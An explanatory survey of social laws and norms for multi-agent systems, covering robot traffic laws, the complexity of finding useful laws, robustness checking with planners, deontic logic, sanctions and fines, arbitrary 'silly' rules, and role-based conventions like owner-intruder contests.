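Traffic Law 2 is more complicated than the rule drivers already use at junctions, giving way to traffic from the right, but Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that simple laws of this kind soon lead to deadlocks, where agents wait for one another forever. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017) developed a program that finds such failures. They demonstrated it on a junction where cars arrive from the north, south, east and west, and all want to drive straight on.

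With no law, cars can crash in the junction. Karpas and colleagues first added a rule that a car waits until the space ahead is clear. This prevents crashes, but four cars can enter together and get stuck, each occupying the space that the next one needs. They then required each car to give way to a car about to enter from its right. If four cars arrive at once, one from each direction, each waits for the car on its right and none can move.

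Their solution treats the two roads differently. Only cars from the north and south have to give way, and no car may enter while the junction is blocked. Cars from the east and west can go first, so the four cars never all wait for one another, and they used the program to confirm that no deadlock remained. The rule "give way to the right" fails here because it treats all four cars alike, and nothing else in the situation determines which one goes first.

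### How hard it is to find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. In a small example, an agent must pass through three doors in a row. It can open the first with action x or y, the second with not-x or z, and the third with not-y or not-z. Each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. If the law forbids not-x so that x opens the first door, the agent needs z at the second. The law must then forbid not-z, which leaves only not-y for the third door, so the law must also forbid y. These three prohibitions let the agent through every door, but the designer cannot settle the doors one at a time, because a prohibition that helps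 at one door can remove an option at another. With 30 such pairs of actions, there are more than a billion ways to choose which action in each pair to forbid.

The problem becomes easy under some conditions. One set of conditions limits how many combinations of actions and laws can change any given state, allows only a fixed number of focal states, and requires the agent to have short plans that always pass through the same states. If the designer drops the requirement on focal states, on plan length, or on passing through the same states, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length is severe, since for an agent with a million states the formula gives about five steps, multiplied by some constant.

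A more practical case is an agent whose state has separate parts, such as a robot's position, its orientation and the position of its arm. A computer can find a useful law efficiently if each part has only a few possible states, only a few laws affect each part, and the number of parts is small compared with the total number of states.

Moses and Tennenholtz argue that NP-completeness is partly good news, because designers can efficiently check a proposed law together with the plans it is meant to allow, so trial and error is often feasible. Designers also do this work only once, before the agents run, and can spend far more time on it than two robots at a junction could. Learning rules from examples is also hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding rules that correctly separate good from bad records of past behaviour is NP-complete.

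### Choosing between useful laws

Several laws may be useful in the same environment. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two ways of choosing between them, one of which is to prefer minimal laws. A useful law is minimal if removing any of its prohibitions would make it no longer useful. Minimal laws give agents more freedom to adapt when their goals change.

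Their example is a ring of stations with several robots. A law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step is useful, but it forbids more than it needs to. They replaced it with two prohibitions:

1. A robot must not stay where it is if the station behind it is occupied.
2. A robot must not move backwards unless both of the two stations behind it are free.

On a ring of 12 stations, a robot at station 5 that wants to reach station 4 needs 11 steps under the clockwise law. Under the minimal law, it can get there in one step if stations 3 and 4 are free.

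The minimal law requires robots to see what is behind them, whereas a blind robot can obey the clockwise law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also considered simplicity, defining one law as simpler than another if it requires agents to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. The clockwise law treats all situations alike, while the minimal law distinguishes three: a robot directly behind, a robot two stations behind, and neither. They compare the minimal law to a rule that lets drivers on a country road overtake if nothing is coming. At night, when drivers cannot reliably see oncoming cars, a complete ban may be better.

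No law for the ring is both minimal and as simple as possible, but a variant of Traffic Law 5 for the grid is. It works for up to 4(n − 1) robots that start on the edge of an n by n grid, or 36 robots on a 10 by 10 grid. In general, even deciding whether a designer can safely lift one particular prohibition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

### Laws that self-interested agents will keep

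Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, looked for laws that agents would obey out of self-interest, unlike a law requiring cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. He assumed cautious agents, which compare actions by the worst payoff each could bring. This assumption suits a company that has promised its clients a certain number of completed tasks. Under a stable law, no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the other agent obeys.

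He found that a law that leaves agents some choice can be stable where a convention is not. Suppose two agents each choose among A, B, C and D, and the designer wants to guarantee each a payoff of at least 1. The table shows an agent's payoff when the other plays A or B.

| Action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
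| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer tells the first agent to play A, the second can switch to D and get 2. If the first must play B, the second can switch to C. So no convention that gives both agents 1 is stable. But if the law only forbids C and D, neither agent knows whether the other will play A or B. An agent that breaks the law might then get 0, so a cautious agent obeys it.

This depends heavily on the agents' caution. An agent that maximises its expected payoff and thinks the other has a 60% chance of playing A expects 1.2 from D, so it breaks the law. If successful cheating had a payoff of 3, the cautious agent would still obey, but the agent maximising its expected payoff would break the law even if it thought A and B equally likely, because it would expect 1.5 from D.

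Some games have no stable law, and finding a stable law is NP-complete. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and treats the choice of a law for self-interested agents as an auction. Designers can also change the payoffs by attaching sanctions to violations.

### When some agents disobey

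Even agents with no reason to cheat can break a law by accident. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that a robot with a faulty sensor may not know which rule applies to it, and the law then guarantees nothing.

The damage a breakdown causes depends on the law. Suppose ten robots are spaced ten squares apart on the snaking route of Traffic Law 1, and one breaks down. The robot behind it has no sensors and runs into it ten steps later. On the lanes of Traffic Law 2, the robot behind would detect the obstacle and stop. This is safer, but a queue would build up and keep robots from their goals.

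One way to measure a system of rules' tolerance for disobedience is k-robustness. A system is k-robust if it still works when up to k agents break its rules. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Michael Wooldridge and others. If each of 100 robots independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on a given day, all of them obey on only 37% of days, but at most three disobey on 98% of days. A 3-robust system would therefore work on far more days than one that fails whenever any robot disobeys.

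Karpas and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" for a different property. A law has it if an agent can reach its goal even when all the others try to stop it, provided they take only actions the law allows. A law with this property could still fail as soon as one agent breaks it.

### Checking and finding laws by computer

Designers can test a law with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a given result. Karpas and colleagues turned the planner into a fault-finder. For n agents, their method creates n + 1 copies of the world:

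1. In its own copy, each agent carries out a plan that reaches its goal when nobody else acts.
2. In the shared copy, all the agents carry out the same plans together, in whatever order the planner chooses.
3. The planner looks for plans that all succeed separately but fail together, because an action becomes impossible, agents wait forever, or an agent ends up short of its goal.

If the planner finds such plans, the law is flawed. If it proves there are none, the law is robust, and each agent can plan as if it were alone. In the original tests, the planner found failures in 63 of 66 problems within five minutes, and usually within seconds. But these problems probably had no robust law, so the tests did not measure how quickly the method could prove that a law is robust.

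Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions*, generalised the method to problems with quantities such as fuel. They illustrate it with two robots on a grid two squares wide and three high. The red robot has to get from the top right corner to the middle square on the left, and the blue robot from the bottom left corner to the middle square on the right. If both go through the middle row, they can collide, and if they wait for each other, they can deadlock. When a law requires them to wait for a clear square and move only anticlockwise, the planner proves that neither failure can happen. The law adds no extra moves, as each robot still needs only two.

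Proving that a law works was harder than finding a flaw. Without a law, the new method found failures in 20 grid problems and 20 problems about transporting passengers by air. With a law, it completed proofs for only 6 grid problems and 10 air transport problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

Some tasks may not suit social laws at all, because a law that stops agents from getting in each other's way does not necessarily make them help each other. In one of the test problems, drivers deliver packages by truck, but some have no truck and must borrow one. Tuisov and colleagues consider a robust law unworkable there, because these drivers depend on others to return the trucks. In another problem, robotic arms have to build towers that satisfy several agents' goals at once, and nobody has yet found a law that ensures this.

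Computers can also search for the law itself. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, wrote a program that tries possible laws and tests each one with the fault-finding method. On the small grid with the red and blue robots, each robot has 14 possible moves, so there are 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to choose which moves to forbid. But the collision in the middle row involves only four moves, and a law that works only by forbidding moves must forbid at least one of them to prevent it. The program can therefore try those four prohibitions first, test each resulting law, and use any new failure to choose the next prohibition. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* applies machine learning to the same problem.

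### When actions can fail

These methods assume that an action always has the result the model predicts. Fernandez and colleagues extended the approach to actions with uncertain results. In one of their examples, two robots start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each must reach the other's corner. Without a law, both may choose the same route and collide. If the law requires both to move clockwise, they always succeed.

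Now suppose each move has a 10% chance of taking a robot to the wrong neighbouring square. If exactly one robot slips, both end up on the same square. The chance of this on the first move alone is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, even though both robots obey the law.

Fernandez and colleagues measure how much a law guarantees, rather than whether it always works. Let E be an agent's expected payoff when it plans optimally and the others do nothing. A system is α-robust if each agent is guaranteed at least αE when every agent obeys the law and follows a plan that would be optimal if it were acting alone. To calculate α, their program finds all such plans and then finds the combination that is worst for each agent.

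A law with a high α can still be worse than one with a lower α. Suppose a strict speed limit gives α = 1 and E = 10, while a looser one gives α = 0.8 and E = 15. The strict law guarantees 10 and the looser one guarantees 12. In the experiments, robots could move slowly and reliably or quickly with a risk of slipping. When robots had to swap corners under a clockwise rule, a law requiring slow movement helped on small grids, but on larger ones the extra time outweighed the benefit of fewer slips. So far, the program can only check laws, and finding them automatically when actions are uncertain is left to future research.

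### Wrong models and changing environments

A proof that a law is robust applies only to the agents and environment in the model. Traffic Law 1, for example, assumes that all robots move at the same speed. If one moves at half speed, a robot ten squares behind will hit it after 20 steps, even if both follow the prescribed route. Karpas and colleagues note that a rule requiring agents to wait for something is useless if the agents cannot detect it.

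Another risk is that agents plan differently from how the model assumes. In the 2017 method, each agent chooses a plan in advance and can wait but never changes it. A real robot might take another route if its way is blocked and enter a situation that the planner never examined. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) presents a method for agents that do revise their plans.

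The environment can also change. The snaking route of Traffic Law 1 uses every square, so a single fallen box makes the law unsafe. Traffic Law 2 is designed for a fixed number of robots, m, because the width of its cells and the length of the long stop both depend on it. The designer can allow for some additional robots, but if more than that arrive, every robot needs a new map. Karpas and colleagues say that their method can easily include agents that arrive at different times and places or have several possible goals, provided the designer lists these possibilities beforehand.

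Shoham and Tennenholtz recognised that designers sometimes cannot work out a law in advance, because they do not know what the agents will be like or because the agents change over time. They suggested that agents might then settle on a law themselves through trial and error.

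## Norms and sanctions

A rule can require agents to act against their own interests, as a law requiring cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does. Designers must then give any agents they do not control a reason to comply. With a norm, that reason comes from what agents expect of one another and how they respond to violations.

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies share a charger, and the rule is that each should leave when its battery reaches 80%. A robot that stays until its battery is full gains at the other's expense. With the payoffs from Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, and A's payoff first, the game looks like this:

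| | B leaves at 80% | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves at 80% | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| A stays | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each robot does better by staying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both left.

### Two expectations behind a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, defines social norms by the expectations of the people who follow them. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

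- They believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation).
- They believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that those others may punish or reward them.

A convention such as keeping right needs only the empirical expectation that others will do the same. In Bicchieri's account, norms apply where interests partly conflict, so a person who expects others to comply might still gain by cheating.

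To see how the two expectations work together, suppose A's designer deducts 4 from its payoff whenever it stays and B leaves, but only if A believes that others think it ought to leave. Taking advantage of B then has a payoff of 3 − 4 = −1. A's expected payoffs are:

| Chance that B leaves | Do others think A ought to leave? | A leaves | A stays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.6 | −1.1 | Leave |
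| 20% | Yes | −2.2 | −1.8 | Stay |
| 90% | No | 0.6 | 2.5 | Stay |

A stops complying if it loses either expectation. When it has both, it should leave if it thinks the probability that B will leave is above one third. If B's designer does the same, it is stable for both agents to leave and also for both to stay. Bicchieri describes this change as turning a game of conflicting interests into a coordination game. The change happens only if the agents care about the norm. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents sustained norms without sanctions, but they were built to comply with the norms they inferred, so the result doesn't explain why other agents would comply.

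Normative expectations can be wrong. People may all obey a rule that most of them privately dislike, because each takes the others' obedience as a sign of support. A norm can also be hard to see in people's behaviour. Bicchieri cites a report on the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. An observer would have seen few people returning favours, even though they worked at night because of the norm that favours must be returned.

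### Representing norms in software

Programs often represent norms with deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951. Its basic operator is O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the standard version with possible worlds. An obligatory act happens in every acceptable world, a permitted act in at least one, and a forbidden act in none. Because there is always at least one acceptable world, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

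The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined the obligation O(p) as □(¬p → s), which means that if p does not happen, a sanction s necessarily follows. Critics objected that many violations go unpunished. According to Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2005), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Anderson replied that s could simply mean that a violation had occurred.

Practical rules also have conditions and deadlines. For example, a robot might have to leave the charger within five minutes of reaching 80% if another robot is waiting. A program can track this obligation by switching it on when both conditions hold, then recording compliance if the robot leaves in time and a violation if it doesn't. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) provides a logic in which an obligation is a feature of the current situation that actions can turn on or off.

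Designers can also make violations impossible. Boella and colleagues contrast a metro station, which nobody can enter without a ticket, with a train that anyone can board at the risk of meeting an inspector. The charger could work like the station and cut the power at 80%. That would make fines unnecessary, but it requires control of the equipment, and it would prevent a robot from charging fully for an emergency. If violations remain possible, designers need to specify what the software should do after one.

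### What to do after breaking a rule

An obligation that applies only when an agent has failed to meet another one is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. Adding a rule against unnecessary orders produces a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963:

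1. The cabinet ought to be full.
2. It ought to be that if the cabinet is full, the agent does not place an order.
3. If the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to place an order.
4. The cabinet is not full.

These instructions make sense together, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Let f mean that the cabinet is full and r that the agent orders more medicine. The four statements become O(f), O(f → ¬r), ¬f → O(r) and ¬f. The first two imply O(¬r), meaning that the agent ought not to order, while the last two imply O(r), meaning that it ought to.

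Rewriting the rules does not help. In this logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the second rule becomes f → O(¬r), it follows from the fact that the cabinet is not full, but so does the absurd rule that if the cabinet is full, the agent ought to order a thousand boxes. If the third rule becomes O(¬f → r), it follows from O(f), but so does the opposite rule, O(¬f → ¬r). Allowing obligations to conflict would be worse. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, a single conflict would then make everything both obligatory and forbidden.

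Many later logics have a separate symbol for conditional obligation. O(r | ¬f) means that the agent ought to order if the cabinet is not full. One way to interpret it is to rank the possible situations:

| Rank | Cabinet | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Full | None |
| 2 | Full | Placed |
| 3 | Not full | Placed |
| 4 | Not full | None |

The best situation overall has a full cabinet and no order. Among situations where the cabinet is not full, the best has an order. All three rules therefore hold without contradiction, and a program that finds the cabinet half empty can look for the best situation it can still achieve. But the logic must limit how programs turn conditional obligations into unconditional ones. If they could reason both from what ought to be true and from what is true, they would again conclude that the agent both ought to order and ought not to.

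Other logics separate the obligations by time. The duty to keep the cabinet full applies until stocks run low, and then the duty to order begins. This works less well when both duties concern the same act. Suppose a program ought not to leak personal data, but if it does, it ought to leak as little as possible. If the program is going to leak data, one might carelessly infer that it ought to leak a little, and therefore that it ought to leak.

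José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguished ideal from actual obligations in 2002. When the shortage can no longer be avoided but the agent can still choose whether to order, the cabinet ideally ought to be full with no order placed, but the agent actually ought to order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. This is less of a problem in software, because designers can program the agent to act on the actual obligation and use the ideal one to record the violation.

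Recent work aims for simpler rules. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations a program derives to be consistent with the facts. In the cabinet example, this would stop the program from using the duty to keep the cabinet full as a reason not to order. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that the solution should be simple because people handle such cases easily. It represents a duty as a rule that holds unless the program can prove an exception.

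Agents trained by trial and error may have no written rules to inspect. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore tests a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been violated, by forcing the agent into a violation and checking whether the contrary-to-duty obligation holds from there. Such an obligation can also involve another party. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) describes a case in which an organisation's failure to meet its obligations creates a further obligation involving the authority responsible for it.

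### How large a fine must be

A fine can make leaving the charger worthwhile even for a robot that does not care about the norm. Suppose the charger's owner always fines a robot F for staying. If B leaves, A gets 1 by leaving and 3 − F by staying, so leaving is better if F is above 2. If B stays, A gets −3 by leaving and −2 − F by staying, so leaving is better if F is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes leaving better for A whatever B does.

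A smaller fine can allow one robot to go on exploiting the other. If F is 1.5, A does better to stay if B leaves (1.5 against 1) but to leave if B stays (−3 against −3.5). If neither robot chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are then those in which one stays and the other leaves.

If the owner catches half of all violations, the expected fine is F/2, so F must exceed 4. In general, if the owner catches a share q of violations, F must exceed 2/q, which is 20 when q is 10%. This calculation assumes that the robots care only about average payoffs and know how likely they are to be caught.

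Mistakes make fines less effective. Suppose the owner catches half of all violations but also fines 10% of the robots that leave on time. Complying then lowers a robot's average fine by only 0.4F, so F must exceed 5. With a fine just above 5, robots that always comply lose about 0.5 per visit to wrongful fines, a sixth of the 3 they gain from cooperating. If the owner instead fines 30% of the robots that leave on time, F must exceed 10, and two robots that always comply average less than −2, which is worse than they would do with no fines and no cooperation.

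Very high fines have another drawback. Boella and colleagues cite the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, who argued that severe penalties for minor offences can increase the total number of offences, because an offender then has little more to lose by committing others. If a robot gets the maximum fine for staying one minute too long, the fine gives it no reason to leave after that, whereas a fine that rises with each minute would.

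### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Sometimes no owner or official can impose fines, and ordinary agents punish violators by refusing to deal with them. This works only if enough agents punish the same acts. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) argue in *What is Law?* that a public classification of acts as wrongful or not can coordinate these agents. In medieval Iceland, for example, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. They focus mainly on law, where an identifiable institution deliberately chooses the classification, but Hadfield and Weingast note that orders based on social norms also classify acts as wrongful or not.

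Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose each buyer pays 10 per round and it costs the seller 6 to deliver what it promised, so an honest sale earns 4. The seller can cheat one buyer in the first round to save that cost. Counting both rounds equally, its total profit over two rounds is:

| What happens | Seller's profit |
|---|---|
| The seller is honest | 16 |
| It cheats and neither buyer boycotts it | 22 |
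| It cheats and one buyer boycotts it in the next round | 18 |
| It cheats and both buyers boycott it in the next round | 14 |

A single buyer cannot deter the seller. If a delivery arrives two hours late and only one buyer considers this a breach, that buyer gives up a round of trade and the seller still gains overall.

Now suppose the buyers judge by private standards, and each recognises a given breach 70% of the time. The seller can expect 22 − 8 × 0.7 = 16.4 from cheating, so it cheats whenever it can. If a public list instead covers 70% of breaches and both buyers act on it, the seller has no reason to commit any breach on the list. It can still commit the other 30% unpunished, but the buyers are much better off. The list has the same advantage as the bell, which sometimes fails to ring but which every robot hears when it rings.

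A buyer also needs a reason to punish a wrong done to someone else. In the model, a buyer that joins a boycott shows that it still supports the public classification. If it stayed out, the others would conclude that the arrangement was over, and it would lose its own protection. It therefore joins only if the classification agrees with its own judgement often enough. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules should be general, stable and open to the concerns of the people who enforce them. But if two buyers out of three are enough to deter the seller, the rules need not serve the third, whose help is not needed. Two large robot fleets might similarly settle on rules that leave out a small company.

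Agents that agree on what is forbidden may still disagree about how to respond to violations. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that the informal rules for punishing violations, called metanorms, vary substantially across societies. If others expect a warning for a late delivery, an agent that responds with a permanent boycott may itself appear to be violating a norm.

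### Why arbitrary rules can help

Some norms benefit nobody directly. The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, make their arrows with dark feathers and mock the one man who uses bright ones, although his choice harms no one. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes such "silly rules" from "important rules", which directly benefit others. It suggests that silly rules might help members of a group judge how reliably the group enforces the important ones.

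One study simulated groups of 100 agents. In each encounter, one agent was a potential victim and another was a bystander, while an outsider decided whether to break a rule. Some agents always punished violations when they were bystanders, and others never did. The outsider obeyed only if the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim received a payoff of 1 if the outsider obeyed and −1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim received 0 either way. Punishers also lost a small amount of payoff in every encounter for showing that they were willing to punish.

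Membership was therefore worthwhile only if more than half the agents were punishers. The agents had to estimate this proportion from their encounters, and could leave for good at any time. Silly encounters came on top of important ones, so if 90% of encounters involved silly rules, an agent had ten encounters for every important one. The researchers compared three situations:

| Situation | Actual punishers | Agents' starting estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
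|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, with confidence | Higher costs and more collapses |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, with little confidence | More members stay, if costs are low |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, with little confidence | The group breaks up sooner, if costs are low |

After a false alarm, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. After meeting a single non-punisher, an unsure agent lowered its estimate of the share of punishers from 60% to 40%, while a confident agent lowered it only to 59%. Silly rules gave unsure agents more evidence at little risk. In a real decline, groups with more silly rules collapsed faster, which was an advantage because members lost an average of 0.2 in each important encounter.

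This depends on the same agents enforcing both kinds of rule. If a town punishes unusual clothes but ignores theft, a newcomer who judges it by its dress code will be too confident that theft will be punished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether adding many machines, such as self-driving cars, that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to tell how well a group enforces its rules.

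In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020; journal version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn how to punish. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, any further berries it ate were worth only 1 point, and the delay made it hard to work out which berry was to blame.

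Agents could also fire a beam, which lost them 20 points and the agent they hit 35. The researchers compared groups with no rule, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that broke a taboo appeared to the others in a different colour. Any agent that then hit it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a rule. They first became better at punishing violators and then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups with an extra taboo on harmless berries ate less poison and were less likely to go back to punishing innocent agents. But their total score was clearly higher only in the middle stages of training, probably in part because punishing agents for eating harmless berries was wasteful. The advantage tended to be greater with more agents or a longer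 delay before the poison took effect, though not consistently.

The experiment does not show how agents might agree on a taboo, since the environment marked the violators and rewarded those who punished them. Arbitrary rules are also useful for testing whether an agent can learn a norm. The 48 invented rules in *Reading the Room* (2026) include replacing "because" with "brimble", a rule that a language model is unlikely to have learned from its training data.

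### Who pays for enforcement

Outside such an experiment, an agent that punishes others often loses utility by doing so. Suppose stopping a robot from overstaying gives each of ten robots 0.5 units of utility but takes 2 from the one that intervenes. The benefits to the group total 5, but each robot would rather let another intervene.

*Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis, 2008) simulated 100 agents in a park, half of whom littered. Littering benefited the litterer but slightly harmed every agent. Some of the agents who did not litter punished those who did, although this lowered their own scores. Litterers stopped littering after enough punishments, and agents whose scores fell too low switched to the other behaviour.

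When each punishment lowered the punisher's score by 0.01, littering disappeared if a quarter or half of the non-litterers were punishers. If only a tenth were, littering declined at first, but the punishers' scores then fell so low that they started littering too, and eventually everyone did. With a quarter as punishers, the norm also survived a deduction of 0.1, but not a deduction of 1. At 0.5, the result varied from run to run.

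Enforcement was easier in another version of the model, where a public source such as a newspaper reported when the park had become too dirty and other non-litterers then joined in the punishment. With a punishment cost of 0.1, the norm now succeeded even if only a tenth of the non-litterers punished regularly. Savarimuthu and colleagues called their results preliminary, and the exact thresholds depend on the payoffs they chose. But spreading the cost over more agents should also help in other settings where a few punishers would otherwise give up.

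Fines may not cover the cost of enforcement. If every robot complies, fines raise no money, and the owner of the charger must still pay for checks. If checking a visit costs 1 and reveals any violation, checking half of all visits costs 0.5 per visit, which is well worth paying when cooperation raises each robot's payoff from −2 to 1. Checking one visit in ten costs only 0.1 per visit, but the fine must then exceed 20, which a small operator may be unable to pay. The robots' owners could share the cost of the checks and appoint one agent to carry them out, so that enforcement no longer depends on volunteers.

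## Norms attached to roles

Robot owners who appoint one agent to carry out checks give it a role. The inspector has a duty that the other robots lack, and the others have a duty to let it do its work. Roles are also useful outside enforcement, because many tasks require agents to do different things. For example, one robot has to wait while another goes through a door, or each has to search a different room.

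### Why identical agents cannot divide the work

Suppose two robots must clean two rooms, and they succeed only if they choose different rooms. If both run the same deterministic program on the same information, they always choose the same room. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) uses a game of this form to show that randomness helps, as it did for the blocked robots in the corridor. But the best the robots can do is choose each room with equal probability, and they still fail half the time.

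A designer who could write a separate program for each robot would send one robot to each room. But there are good reasons to use identical programs. Sudhakara and Nayyar point out that people would expect a self-driving car company to run the same software in all its cars, and that agents in a changing population may not know their own number.

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors cannot break this symmetry without randomness, as Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) recount in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. Random choice works less well in larger groups. If three robots choose among three rooms at random, they all pick different rooms in only 6 of 27 cases (22%). Having the robots choose one after another does not avoid the problem, because they would first have to agree on an order. Patil and colleagues solve it by having the agents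 broadcast random numbers and rank themselves by the results, but this requires explicit communication.

Agents collide less often when they have spare options. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that two agents choosing independently among K tasks, with the same probabilities, pick different tasks with probability at most 1 − 1/K. With eight tasks, this limit is 7/8. But to finish all eight in four steps, the agents must avoid a collision at every step, which has a chance of at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Agents that can try again usually separate eventually, but each collision wastes a step.

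Roles let agents coordinate without relying on chance. If one robot has role A and the other has role B, the rule "A cleans room 1 and B cleans room 2" works every time. Both robots can run the same program, since the role is part of its input. Each robot must know its own role, no two robots may believe they hold the same one, and all must associate each role with the same duties.

### Owners and intruders

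Roles can also settle conflicts over a resource. Biologists study such conflicts with the hawk-dove game, which also applies to two robots that need the same charging bay. The bay is worth 4, and each robot can fight for it or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers damage of 10, so each robot's average payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If both yield, they share the bay.

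| | B fights | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Let h be the probability that the other robot fights. Fighting has an expected payoff of −3h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 7h, and yielding has an expected payoff of 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. These are equal at h = 0.4, so without roles, the stable outcome that treats both robots alike is for each to fight with probability 0.4. Each robot then earns 1.2 on average, and 16% of contests end in a fight.

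Now suppose that in every contest one robot, the owner, is at the bay first, and both follow the rule "the owner fights, the intruder yields". A robot that is the owner half the time averages 2. It has no reason to deviate in either role, because an owner gets 4 by fighting and would get 2 by yielding, while an intruder gets 0 by yielding and would get −3 by fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed such contests using the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no mutant strategy can outperform once the whole population has adopted it.

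Neither robot needs to be certain what the other will do. An owner should fight if it is more than 60% sure that the intruder will yield, and an intruder should yield if it is more than 40% sure that the owner will fight.

The opposite rule, under which the intruder fights and the owner yields, would be just as stable in this game and would also average 2, so the owner's priority is a convention. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that the opposite rule is almost nonexistent in nature, and that to explain this, theorists have had to assume further differences between owners and intruders, such as owners valuing the resource more. Designers can choose either rule, provided they all choose the same one. Two robots with opposite rules, like the drivers who learned different rules from the same crossings, would both fight half the time and both yield half the time.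 Each would average −0.5, which is worse than having no roles.

Such rules are stable only if fighting is damaging enough, as Parker and Rubenstein note in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. If the loser suffered damage of 3 instead of 10, an intruder would average 0.5 from fighting an owner and get nothing by yielding, so it would fight.

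The biological evidence is mixed. *Game theory in biology* (2023) describes an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An experimenter caught the male that owned a patch and released him after another male had moved in. The new owner always won the brief contest that followed, as the rule predicts. But in later observations, a male that had left his patch for a while typically won it back from the newcomer.

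### When both think they are the owner

So far, both robots have known their roles. Suppose instead that in a share e of contests each robot believes it arrived first, perhaps because they approached the bay from opposite sides. They then fight and average −3. The average over all contests falls to 2(1 − e) − 3e = 2 − 5e, which is less than the 1.2 they would earn without roles once e exceeds 0.16.

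The robots may nevertheless keep following the rule. A robot that believes it is the owner faces another robot that believes the same with probability 2e/(1 + e). Fighting remains its best choice as long as this probability is below 0.4, or e is below 0.25. A robot that believes it is the intruder should also still yield. At e = 0.2, an apparent owner expects 1.67 from fighting and 1.33 from yielding, yet the average payoff at this error rate is only 1. When e is between 0.16 and 0.25, the rule therefore leaves the robots worse off than random play, but no robot can gain by abandoning it alone.

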